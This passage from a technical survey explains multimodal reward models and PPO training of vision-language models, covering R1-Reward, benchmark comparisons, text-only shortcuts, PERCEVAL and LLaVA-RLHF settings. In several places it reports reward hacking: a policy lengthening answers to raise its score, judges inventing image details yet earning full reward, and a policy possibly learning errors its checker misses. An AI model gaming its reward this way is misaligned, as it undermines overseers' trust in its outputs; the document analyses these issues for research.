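*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also has a model compare two answers, but trains it by reinforcement learning to reason before choosing. The model, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes an analysis and ends with a 1 or a 2 to indicate the better answer. A program can check this choice against the human label in the dataset.

GPT-4o first wrote analyses for 200,000 preference pairs, and the judge learned the format from these by SFT. Reinforcement learning then used only the harder pairs, which GPT-4o had judged correctly only after two or more attempts, or had got wrong three times. The reward was

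$$R = V\,(1 + 0.5\,C) + 0.5\,F$$

where $V$ is 1 for the right verdict, $C$ is 1 if the verdict follows from the analysis, and $F$ is 1 for the required format. Otherwise each is 0. A right verdict in the right format earns 2 if it follows from the analysis and 1.5 if it does not, while a wrong verdict earns at most 0.5.

The consistency term addresses a problem from early runs, in which the judge's analysis sometimes favoured answer 2 but the judge then chose answer 1. If answer 1 was correct, the reward reinforced the mismatch, and the analysis gradually became irrelevant to the choice. A second VLM now checks that the analysis and the choice agree. Because $C$ is multiplied by $V$, the judge gets no bonus for a wrong choice that matches its analysis. But no term compares the analysis with the image, so a judge can describe things that are not there, pick the right answer and still receive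 the full reward of 2.

Right-or-wrong verdicts also caused numerical problems. Reinforcement learning often rescales the rewards in a batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If 255 of 256 answers are judged right, the reward for the wrong one is about 16 standard deviations below the mean, and the resulting update can badly damage the model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues ignored any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. This made training stable, but in a batch like this one it discards the only answer judged wrong.

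They also trained two of the other designs on the same 200,000 pairs, starting from the same 7B model, and tested them all on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o wrote the critiques for the critique model, and these may have been less accurate than the human notes used for the original critique model.

| Design | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 56.7 | 56.0 | 48.7 | 56.4 |
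| Critique, then score | 61.0 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| Compare both answers with reasoning, SFT only | 59.9 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 |

Each step helped overall, and the largest gains were in detecting hallucinations. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say the SFT version outperforms the critique model mainly because it sees both answers at once. That is plausible, because when two answers disagree about an object, the judge can check the image for that object.

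Sampling 15 verdicts and taking the majority raised R1-Reward's overall accuracy to 76.5%. Voting had added very little in Hu and colleagues' tests of general-purpose judges. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also report that at least one of the 15 verdicts was correct for nearly every pair, and conclude that the model could potentially classify every pair correctly. That doesn't follow, because there are only two possible verdicts, and 15 coin tosses would produce the correct one at least once 99.997% of the time.

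### Scores on the benchmarks

VL-RewardBench divides its pairs into general instructions, hallucination and reasoning. *BaseReward* (2025) explains the benchmark's two summary scores. Overall accuracy is the share of all pairs that the judge gets right, while the macro average is the mean of the three category accuracies, which stops the largest category from dominating. Zang and colleagues' scalar model, IXC-2.5-Reward, scores 65.8% overall, but its macro average is (84.7 + 62.5 + 62.9) / 3 = 70.0%, because its best category is also the smallest.

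| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1 | 70.7 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward, 7B | 45.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward, 7B | 84.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
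| R1-Reward, 7B | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 | 71.4 |

These scores date from the first half of 2025, and the companies have since replaced all the commercial models in the table. The table is more useful for comparing designs than for choosing a judge today.

A 72-billion-parameter model scored 39.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because it declared ties. Zang and colleagues point out that general-purpose VLMs often do this on the general questions, whereas two scalar scores are almost never equal. Part of IXC-2.5-Reward's lead in that category may therefore come from always picking one answer.

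R1-Reward leads IXC-2.5-Reward by 6.1 points overall but only 1.4 points on the macro average. The macro average is probably the safer figure, because R1-Reward's reported overall score does not match its category results. With the mix of categories that the scores of GPT-4o and IXC-2.5-Reward imply, those results should give about 77% overall, but the reported figure is 71.9%. Both models also trained partly on RLAIF-V, whose training data overlaps with about a quarter of the benchmark, so either score could be too high.

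A reward model's accuracy depends on more than its design. Of the two scalar models in these tables, IXC-2.5-Reward scores 65.8% and the one Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained scores 56.4%. IXC-2.5-Reward started from a different model and, by their count, had more than a million training pairs. MM-RLHF-Reward has a more sophisticated design but scores lower than both, although it ranked 85% of pairs correctly on data from its own source.

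R1-Reward scored 82.2% on the benchmark by Yasunaga and colleagues, about ten points above the best commercial judges it was compared with. IXC-2.5-Reward and MM-RLHF-Reward both scored about 67%. According to Zhang, Lu and colleagues, this benchmark overlaps less with R1-Reward's training data, so it is better evidence that the method generalises.

The same judge's results can also vary with the procedure. On the 170 pairs from MM-RLHF, GPT-4o ranks 74% correctly according to Zhang, Yu and colleagues, but 58% according to Zhang, Lu and colleagues. This 16-point gap is larger than most of the differences between designs.

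Multimodal RewardBench 2 is the best comparison of newer judges, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall accuracy on its reasoning pairs. However, much of the benchmark tests how well judges score generated pictures. *RubricRM* (2026), for example, uses the benchmark's 1,000 text-to-image pairs and its image-editing pairs for this purpose. A good result on those pairs is weak evidence of how well a judge scores written answers.

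### Whether reward models use the image

A reward model can do well on all these tests by judging how an answer is written. IXC-2.5-Reward is sensitive to style even on text alone. RM-Bench, a benchmark for language models, tests whether judges can tell small differences in content from differences in style. IXC-2.5-Reward's accuracy on it falls from 87.5% on the easy track to 47.4% on the hard one.

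Text-only shortcuts also explain why the reward models in *The Devil Is in the Details* ranked answers almost as well without the images on familiar data. The researchers turned InternVL2-8B into a scalar reward model and trained separate copies on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. They removed the images from training, testing or both. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset.

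| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

A model that had never seen an image lost only 1.2 points on average. The clearest case is POVID, where the hallucinations inserted into rejected answers often describe things the question didn't ask about. A model can be right almost every time by rejecting off-topic answers, without learning anything about images.

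When the researchers tested each model on the two datasets it had not trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. In one such test, the POVID model scored 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Answer length explains only part of the drop. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, so a preference for short answers learned on POVID would fail on RLHF-V. But the text-only models remained highly accurate on test pairs balanced for length, so they must have learned subtler patterns too.

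These results show that the images were unnecessary, but the models may still have used them. Some text-only accuracy is also legitimate, because an answer can be unhelpful or contradict itself whatever the image shows. For a more direct measure, the researchers split the unfamiliar test pairs into those a text-only reward model got right and those it got wrong, then tested the ordinary reward model on each group. Its accuracy was 39.5 points lower, on average, on the pairs the text-only model got wrong, which suggests that the two models used much the same cues. The gap may overstate the reliance on shortcuts, because two models with the same starting weights and training pairs will also share mistakes unrelated to shortcuts.

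A stricter test scores the same two answers against two different images. For example, one photograph might show the parked motorcycle and the other a woman riding it. "Nobody is riding it" should score higher for the first image, and "a woman is riding it" should score higher for the second. A model that ignores the image gives each answer the same score both times, so it gets exactly one of the two comparisons right. It therefore can't score above 50% on a set made entirely of such matched pairs.

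The same researchers also tried to correct the problem during training. They trained a text-only model alongside the main reward model to identify pairs that can be judged from the wording alone. The main model's training then put more weight on pairs the text-only model got wrong, because those require the image. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. The method needs no new labels, and nobody has to identify the shortcuts, which the researchers think would be impractical in large datasets. It cannot help much with a dataset like POVID if the wording reveals the preferred answer in almost every pair.

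They also suggest why the model learns these shortcuts. An image contains a lot of fine detail, most of it irrelevant to any one question, while an answer is short and its wording is easy to learn from. Giving the model more image patches affected how well it generalised, but did not solve the problem for every dataset.

Reasoning before the verdict may help, but it does not guarantee that the judge uses the image. A critique can be fluent and consistent with the verdict but still describe the image incorrectly.

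### Checking each claim about the image

The reward models described so far give a whole answer one score. If a long answer gets nine details right and one wrong, that score doesn't show which one is wrong. A process reward model scores each step of the answer. For text this is expensive, because people have to label every step and some steps only prove right or wrong later. Many steps in an answer about an image are easier to judge, because a claim such as "the truck is to the left of the car" can be checked against the picture immediately.

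*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a model, PERCEVAL. Given an image, a question and an answer, it checks the answer's claims about the image one at a time, then lists the exact phrases that are wrong. If it finds none, it outputs that the answer is correct. Its training questions came mainly from visual search, where the answer depends on a small object in a large image. Qwen2.5-VL models answered the questions, a stronger model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the perceptual errors, and PERCEVAL learned to reproduce the marked-up analysis by SFT. PERCEVAL automatically finds the kind of errors that RLHF-V paid people to find and correct word by word, but it makes mistakes of its own.

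Min and colleagues used the flagged phrases to adjust GRPO. In ordinary GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage $\hat{A}$, which measures how much better that answer did than others to the same question. PERCEVAL lowers it for the tokens in flagged phrases:

$$\hat{A}'_t = \hat{A} - \alpha \, m_t \, |\hat{A}|$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, and $\alpha$, which they set to 0.1, is the strength of the penalty. In a failed answer with an advantage of −1, a flagged token gets −1.1, so training discourages it slightly more than the other tokens. In a successful answer with an advantage of 1, it gets 0.9, so training still encourages a hallucination in a correct answer, though slightly less than the words around it.

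Even this light touch improved most results. The table compares 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL after GRPO with and without PERCEVAL.

| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with PERCEVAL | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with PERCEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (finding small objects) | 80.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK (basic visual skills) | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
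| MathVision (competition maths) | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

The gains are modest. On V*, which has 191 questions, the 3B model answered six more correctly and the 7B model four more. The gains in maths are more interesting, because the researchers applied PERCEVAL only to perception questions and trained on maths with ordinary GRPO. They infer that better perception carries over to problems that depend on reading a diagram.

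The penalty has to be small. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the 3B model scored 78.5 on V*, below GRPO alone. Min and colleagues think this is because PERCEVAL flags whole phrases, so a large penalty also penalizes the harmless words in them. They chose 0.1 using results on some of the benchmarks in the main comparison, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

PERCEVAL can also repair answers after training. When it flags a phrase, the system cuts the answer just before it and has the VLM continue from there. This repeats until PERCEVAL finds no more errors or the attempts run out. With up to 16 attempts, the 3B model scored 89.5 on V*, compared with 85.9 for a majority vote over 16 complete answers. Voting stopped improving after eight samples, presumably because the model kept making the same perceptual mistakes.

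PERCEVAL checks only for false statements, so an answer that leaves out the important object passes, and a claim that its vision encoder cannot check may pass too. Min and colleagues report that the share of answers PERCEVAL flagged fell early in training and then levelled off. They present this as evidence against reward hacking, but a policy that had learned to make errors that PERCEVAL misses could produce the same curve. Testing process reward models independently requires labels for individual steps. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists two benchmarks that have them. SVIP converts lines of reasoning into small visual programs so that software can label each step, while VLRMBench combines AI annotation with human checks and also tests whether a model can explain the errors it finds.

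## How PPO trains a vision-language model

PPO improves the policy in many small steps, and the updated policy writes new answers for each one.

PPO needs four models. Simpler methods leave out one of them, the critic, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook. With a VLM, all four models normally take the image as input.

### Where the image enters the four models

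The sizes in this table are those of the 7B version of LLaVA-RLHF.

| Model | Input | Output | Updated during PPO? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Image, question, answer so far | Probabilities for the next token | Yes | 7B |
| Reference model | Image, question, finished answer | Probabilities for the tokens the policy chose | No | 7B |
| Reward model | Image, facts about it, question, finished answer | One score | No | 13B |
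| Critic | Image, question, answer so far | Predicted remaining reward at each token | Yes | 13B |

An image makes each sequence much longer. A 24-token question and a 100-token answer total 124 tokens, and adding 576 visual tokens brings the total to 700, or 5.6 times as many. After the answer is finished, all four models process this longer sequence, and the policy and critic process it again in every round of updates.

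Writing the answer slows down less, because the policy processes all the visual tokens together and then spends most of its time producing text token by token. But it must keep intermediate results for every visual token in memory until the answer is complete. In a 7B model with the dimensions of Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-RLHF, these results take about 0.5 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision. That is 300 megabytes per image, or 19 gigabytes when the policy writes 64 answers at once. Many newer models have attention layers that store less.

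The weights of the four models in the table also take up memory. Their 40 billion parameters need 80 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Training all of the policy's and critic's parameters with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, which would raise that total to about 360 gigabytes.

Sun and colleagues avoided most of this with LoRA at rank 64. LoRA at this rank adds the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 64 and 64 by 4,096, to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. The thin matrices have 0.5 million entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. They applied LoRA to the attention and feed-forward layers, which comes to about 160 million trained parameters in a 7B model. LoRA also lets the policy and reference model share one copy of the original weights, since the policy without its PPO matrices is the reference model. If the reward model and critic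 share a copy as well, the 80 gigabytes fall to about 40.

OpenRLHF, an open-source training framework, can also save memory by putting all four models and the program that generates answers on the same GPUs, with a sleep mode that lets them share memory.

Models that use the same frozen vision encoder can also share its output, so the encoder needs to run only once per image. LLaVA-RLHF's 7B policy and 13B reward model take images at different resolutions, so they need at least two runs per image.

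### From one score to a reward for every token

One PPO step goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of images and questions.
2. The policy writes an answer to each question. The program records the probability of every token the policy chose. The policy as it was at this moment is known as the old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
3. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens.
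4. The program combines the score and the KL penalty into a reward for each token.
5. The critic predicts the remaining reward at each token, and the program uses these predictions to estimate advantages.
6. The program updates the policy and critic, often in several passes over the batch, then discards the answers.

The equations for steps 4 to 6 follow Shen and colleagues, with the image added. Let $s_t = (I, x, y_{<t})$ stand for everything the policy has in front of it when it chooses token $t$, and let $R$ be the score of the whole answer. The reward for token $t$ is

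$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

Every token's reward includes a KL penalty, but only the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model gets a small bonus instead of a penalty. Over many answers, these terms average out to the KL divergence.

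For example, the policy might answer the question about the parked motorcycle with "Nobody is riding it", where each word is a token. If the policy gives "Nobody" a probability of 0.10 and the reference model gives it 0.05, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the word's reward is $-0.1 \times \ln 2 = -0.07$. In this example, the two models agree on the other three words, so those have no penalty, and the score is 1.2.

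### Estimating advantages with the critic

A score of 1.2 is good news if the policy usually gets 0.2 on this question and bad news if it usually gets 2. The critic supplies this expectation. Its prediction $V(s_t)$ is the reward still to come after the answer so far. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) compares successive predictions:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma \lambda A_{t+1}$$

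Here $\delta_t$ measures how much better the outcome at token $t$ was than the critic had predicted one token earlier. The advantage $A_t$ adds up these differences from token $t$ to the end of the answer, where both $V$ and $A$ are zero. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards when it is below 1, but it is usually 1 for language models because an answer always ends. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the later differences get.

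With invented predictions from the critic, the motorcycle answer gives these advantages for $\gamma = 1$:

| Token | Reward $r_t$ | Critic's prediction before the token | $A_t$ with $\lambda = 0$ | $A_t$ with $\lambda = 0.95$ | $A_t$ with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.07 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| is | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| riding | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
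| it | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

"Nobody" gets most of the credit at every setting, because the critic's prediction jumps from 0.20 to 0.90 after that word. This jump is only possible if the critic uses the image. A critic that ignores the image might lower its prediction to −0.50 after "Nobody", since most questions about a rider come with a picture of one. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of "Nobody" would then be −0.07 − 0.50 − 0.20 = −0.77, and training would discourage the correct word.

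With $\lambda = 1$, the predictions after "Nobody" cancel out, and the token's advantage stays at 0.93. A critic that ignores the image still makes the estimates noisier, but it no longer pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. The drawback is that each token gets credit or blame for everything that follows it. If a long description starts well but goes wrong in its last sentence, the lower score also reduces the advantage of the accurate opening.

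### Updating the policy and the critic

To use the same answers for several updates, PPO keeps track of how far the policy has moved since it wrote them:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

It then maximises the clipped objective

$$L_{\text{policy}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

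where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. The usual $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The old policy gave "Nobody" a probability of 0.10, and its advantage is positive, so the update raises that probability. At 0.12 the ratio reaches 1.2, and this answer gives no further reason to go higher. For a token with a negative advantage, the push stops when the ratio falls to 0.8.

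The limit is soft because updates from other answers in the batch change the same weights and can push a ratio above 1.2 or below 0.8. If a ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula keeps the unclipped term, so the update can still correct it.

PPO limits the ratio of a word's new probability to its old one, so rare words gain probability slowly. With a limit of 20% per step, a word with a probability of 0.60 can rise to 0.72 in one step, but a word at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06 and needs 13 steps to pass 0.50. A VLM that has learned to name a rider in every picture of a motorcycle will therefore be slow to learn to answer "nobody" when there is no rider.

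The critic trains on the same answers by minimising its squared error:

$$L_{\text{critic}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{R}_t)^2\big], \qquad \hat{R}_t = A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$$

$V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction before the update. With $\lambda = 1$, the target $\hat{R}_t$ is the reward that followed. At the start of the motorcycle answer, the target was 0.93 + 0.20 = 1.13, so the critic's first prediction should move from 0.20 towards 1.13. Some implementations also clip the change in the critic's predictions, although Shen and colleagues note that many do not.

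### The old policy and the reference model

PPO compares the policy with two earlier versions of itself. The ratio $\rho_t$ compares it with the old policy, which changes at every step, and limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. The KL penalty compares it with the reference model, a fixed copy of the SFT model, and grows with the policy's total distance from that copy. The old policy and the reference model are identical only at the start of training.

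In their paper on IXC-2.5-Reward, Zang and colleagues instead write the ratio with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the denominator, and define it as IXC-2.5, the SFT model. The difference between the two ratios becomes large as training proceeds. Suppose that after 300 steps the reference model still gives "Nobody" a probability of 0.05, the old policy gives it 0.40 and the current policy 0.42. The standard ratio is 0.42 / 0.40 = 1.05, which leaves room for a further increase. The ratio to the reference model is 0.42 / 0.05 = 8.4. With this ratio, a positive advantage would have stopped raising the word's probability at 0.06, and a negative one would now push it down eight times as hard as under the standard formula.

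Taken literally, the published formula would therefore leave the policy very little room to learn. Zang and colleagues probably used the standard ratio in training and wrote both models with the same symbol, but the equation alone isn't enough to tell. Anyone implementing PPO from the paper should use the old policy in the ratio.

A team should monitor the policy's distance from the reference model separately from the distance between successive policies. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, lists a KL measure for each. The ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old policy's should stay near 1. A value such as 2 or 0.1 means that single updates are too drastic, even if the policy is still close to the reference model.

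### LLaVA-RLHF's settings

Sun and colleagues trained on about 72,000 prompts: 50,000 of the LLaVA conversations they had held back from SFT, 12,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 10,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2. They used only the first question of each LLaVA conversation, because the later ones follow synthetic answers that may already contain hallucinations. A policy trained to continue from such answers could learn to build on false statements.

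| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| LoRA rank | 64 |
| Answers per PPO step | 512 |
| PPO steps | About 500, or four rounds through the prompts |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00003, then decreasing |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.1, constant |
| $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ | 1 and 1 |
| Critic's starting model | The reward model |
| Longest answer | 896 tokens |

The policy generated roughly 250,000 answers, and the reward model scored every one. People had compared only 10,000 pairs of answers, so nearly all the training signal came from the reward model generalising from those comparisons.

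A critic initialised from the reward model can already use the image and, to some extent, recognise a good answer. But the reward model was trained on complete answers, and the critic must also learn to score an answer after two or three words, when the important claim may not have appeared yet. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes an option that keeps the policy fixed for the first updates while the critic adjusts.

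A KL coefficient of 0.1 is high by current standards. The default is 0.05 in Hugging Face's trainer, 0.01 in OpenRLHF and 0.001 in LightRFT, a framework from the OpenDILab group that includes a PPO trainer for VLMs. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the range of the reward model's scores, because a model whose scores spread over ten points needs a larger coefficient than one whose scores spread over one point.

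### Penalties for length and incomplete answers, and a bonus for correct ones

Sun and colleagues added three terms to the reward model's score, because their policy had learned to raise its reward by writing more. The full score of an answer with $n$ tokens was

$$R = r(I, x, y) + c\,\frac{n}{896} + 2 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 8 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{incomplete}]$$

The length coefficient $c$ was −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning, where longer answers earned a small bonus. Sun and colleagues call the third term a correctness penalty, but it adds 2 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It applies only to the questions with a known answer, which come from VQA-v2 and A-OKVQA.

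Two answers with invented scores illustrate the effect of the length term. One has 90 tokens, includes a hallucination and gets 2.0 from the reward model. The other has 12 tokens, is correct and gets 1.5. Both answers are complete, and the correctness bonus does not apply.

| Answer | Reward model's score | With $c = -10$ | With $c = -40$ | With $c = +2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tokens, hallucinated | 2.0 | 1.00 | −2.02 | 2.25 |
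| 12 tokens, correct | 1.5 | 1.37 | 0.96 | 1.53 |

The penalty for general questions reverses the order, so the correct answer scores higher, but the penalty uses no information about the picture. If the long answer were correct and the short one were the hallucination, the long and short answers would get the same totals as before, and the hallucination would score higher. With $c = -10$, 45 extra tokens cancel a lead of 0.5 in the reward model's score, whatever those tokens contain. The length penalty reduces hallucination only to the extent that longer answers contain more of it, which Sun and colleagues say they tend to.

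The coefficient for detailed descriptions is surprisingly severe, given that these questions ask for long answers. A 100-token difference between two descriptions makes a 4.5-point difference in reward, more than twice the gap between a right and a wrong multiple-choice answer. Sun and colleagues also rescaled the advantages across each batch, so large differences on descriptions would make the other questions count for less.

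The penalty of 8 for incomplete answers outweighs the bonus for long reasoning, so the model can't raise its reward by writing until it runs out of tokens. An answer that reaches the limit of 896 tokens without finishing gains 2.5 points for length but loses 8. Hugging Face recommends a similar penalty for answers without an end token.

These values may not transfer to other software. OpenRLHF, for example, limits rewards to between −10 and 10 by default. With $c = -40$, the length term alone reaches −10 at 224 tokens. If the reward model's score is near zero, all longer descriptions would get the same reward, and the length term would not train the policy to shorten a description from 600 tokens to 300.

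### How Zang and colleagues trained IXC-2.5-Chat

Zang and colleagues used their reward model to train a policy, IXC-2.5-Chat. They wanted to improve open-ended conversation and instruction following without losing the SFT model's ability to read documents or solve maths problems. So they chose mostly chat and instruction prompts, with some on text-rich documents, mathematical reasoning and video.

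The prompts came from the preference data used to train the reward model. This helps because reward models are more accurate on familiar material, but only partly, since the answers are new and move further from the training data as the policy changes.

The average score from Zang and colleagues' reward model varied between kinds of task, which makes the critic important. Suppose chat answers average 2 and document answers average −1. If the program compared every answer with the overall average of 0.5, a poor chat answer with a score of 1 would look good, and a good document answer with a score of 0 would look bad. The policy would learn from the type of question instead of the quality of its answer. With a critic that has learned both averages, the program compares the chat answer with 2 and the document answer with −1, which removes the problem. Zang and colleagues started their critic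 from IXC-2.5-Reward, whose scores already reflected these differences.

Instead of adding a length penalty during PPO, they relied on their earlier filtering of the preference data.

### When generation and training process the image differently

Most current systems use a fast program, often vLLM, to generate answers and another to train the model. Both have to resize the image, cut it into patches and convert the pixels to numbers. The resulting pixel values can differ slightly between the two programs, whereas text tokens are whole numbers that either match or don't. Even a small difference in pixel values can change the model's output a lot.

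PPO is sensitive to this because the ratio $\rho_t$ is supposed to start at exactly 1. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training program gives it 0.38, the ratio is 0.76 before any learning has happened, which is already outside the clipping range. If the token has a negative advantage, PPO will not push its probability down any further.

Anyscale's *Introducing Vision-Language Reinforcement Learning in SkyRL* reports that in early versions of SkyRL, a training library, the generation and training programs computed different token probabilities because of differences in image processing and numerical precision. The developers tried two ways of preparing the images separately for training. In tests on geometry problems with diagrams, both caused the probabilities to drift and the reward to collapse, and the problem was worse with a 4B model than with a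 2B one. The developers fixed this by having vLLM prepare each image and question once and passing the result to both generation and training. Training then remained stable with the 4B model.

The two programs may still compute different probabilities from identical inputs, because they do the arithmetic differently. Prime Intellect warns in its framework's documentation that this mismatch is higher for VLMs than for text models, especially with several images. OpenRLHF can correct for it by weighting each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. One version limits extreme weights, and another drops the affected tokens.

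### Long and uneven inputs

Images also cause a problem when a sequence exceeds the maximum length, because the tokens and image data can stop matching. Prime Intellect's framework cuts the tokens to fit but leaves the image data unchanged. If two images need 600 visual tokens each and the limit is 1,000, at least 200 visual tokens are lost while the image data still covers all 1,200. Prime Intellect advises in its documentation setting the limit above the longest example. In its guide *Vision Reinforcement Learning (VLM RL)*, Unsloth sets the limit to 16,384 tokens for Qwen2.5-VL-7B so that the image fits.

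LightRFT checks for this kind of error. According to OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.ppo_trainer_vl*, the trainer skips a batch if the number of image tokens differs from the number of image features. This prevents a crash but can distort the training data. If shortened sequences cause the mismatches, the skipped batches will mostly be those with large images or many images.

Text-only training often avoids wasted computation by packing, which joins several short examples into one long sequence. OpenRLHF doesn't support packing for VLMs because packing breaks the match between image tokens and images. Without packing, a program may have to pad short examples to the length of the longest. Four examples of 700, 900, 1,500 and 4,000 tokens would then take up 16,000 positions, of which 8,900 are padding. Prime Intellect's framework avoids the padding by processing each example that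 contains images separately, but this makes batches on the GPU smaller.

The image must stay available until the training step ends. For each answer, LightRFT stores the processed pixels, the probabilities from the policy and reference model, the critic's predictions and the reward, according to OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.fast_exp_maker*. It also keeps the original image, because a reward model on another server may need to process it differently. At 32-bit precision, 512 images take up about 0.7 gigabytes at 336 by 336 pixels and 11 gigabytes at 1,344 by 1,344. *Universal and Efficient Loading Balancing for RL Training of Large Multimodal Models* reports that large files can also slow down loading, and that uneven sequence lengths leave some GPUs idle.

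Freezing the vision encoder simplifies several of these tasks. OpenRLHF then only has to train the language model's weights and copy them to the generating program after each update. Prime Intellect freezes the encoder by default. Unsloth recommends freezing it when LoRA is combined with fast generation, because vLLM does not support LoRA on the vision layers. Some teams may freeze the encoder because of their software, even when their model's main weakness is visual detail.

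Software support also limits who can use PPO on VLMs. LightRFT has a critic that takes the image as input, but OpenRLHF, according to its guide, does not support the PPO critic in VLM training, so its users need a method without one, such as GRPO. Large companies can write their own software, and both ByteDance and StepFun have used PPO on recent VLMs. A smaller team that relies on OpenRLHF would have to add the critic itself to reproduce LLaVA-RLHF's procedure on a current VLM.

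## What PPO training gained and what it cost

In 2023, Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF in two sizes, each starting from an SFT model of the same size. Comparing each model with its starting point shows what RLHF added, including the effects of the fact-augmented reward model and the extra reward terms.

| Measure, SFT → RLHF | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench, all questions | 86.3 → 94.1 | 85.2 → 95.6 |
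| LLaVA-Bench, conversation | 88.8 → 93.0 | 85.8 → 93.9 |
| LLaVA-Bench, detailed description | 74.6 → 79.0 | 75.5 → 82.5 |
| LLaVA-Bench, complex reasoning | 95.0 → 109.5 | 93.9 → 110.1 |
| MMHal-Bench score, out of 6 | 1.76 → 2.05 | 2.43 → 2.53 |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 67% → 68% | 55% → 57% |
| MMBench | 52.1 → 51.4 | 57.5 → 60.1 |
| POPE (F1) | 82.7 → 81.5 | 82.8 → 81.9 |

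Both model sizes gained a lot on LLaVA-Bench, where a score above 100 means that GPT-4 rated the VLM's answers higher than those of text-only GPT-4. The largest gains were on complex reasoning, which was also the only kind of training question with a length bonus. The results on hallucination, the problem Sun and colleagues set out to solve, were much weaker. The MMHal-Bench score rose, but the share of answers with a hallucination did not fall at either size.

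### How the score can rise without fewer hallucinations

MMHal-Bench has 12 questions of each of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and objects that are not in the image. Sun and colleagues wrote the questions for photographs from the OpenImages collection. GPT-4 rates each answer on this scale:

| Rating | Hallucination? | How informative the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | Very, with good analysis or reasoning |
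| 5 | No | Very |
| 4 | No | Somewhat |
| 3 | No | Not |
| 2 | Yes | Very |
| 1 | Yes | Somewhat |
| 0 | Yes | Not |

The MMHal-Bench score is the average rating, while the hallucination rate is the share of answers rated 0, 1 or 2. A model can therefore raise its score without changing its hallucination rate by adding useful detail, which takes a false answer from 0 to 2 or a true one from 3 to 6. With hallucinations in 65 of the 96 answers, the score could be anywhere from 0.97 to 3.29.

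The 7B model gained about 28 rating points across the 96 answers, while the number of answers containing a hallucination rose from 64 to 65. The 13B model gained only about 10 points, and its hallucinated answers rose from 53 to 55. It gained 11 points on questions about missing objects and lost 12 on counting questions. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

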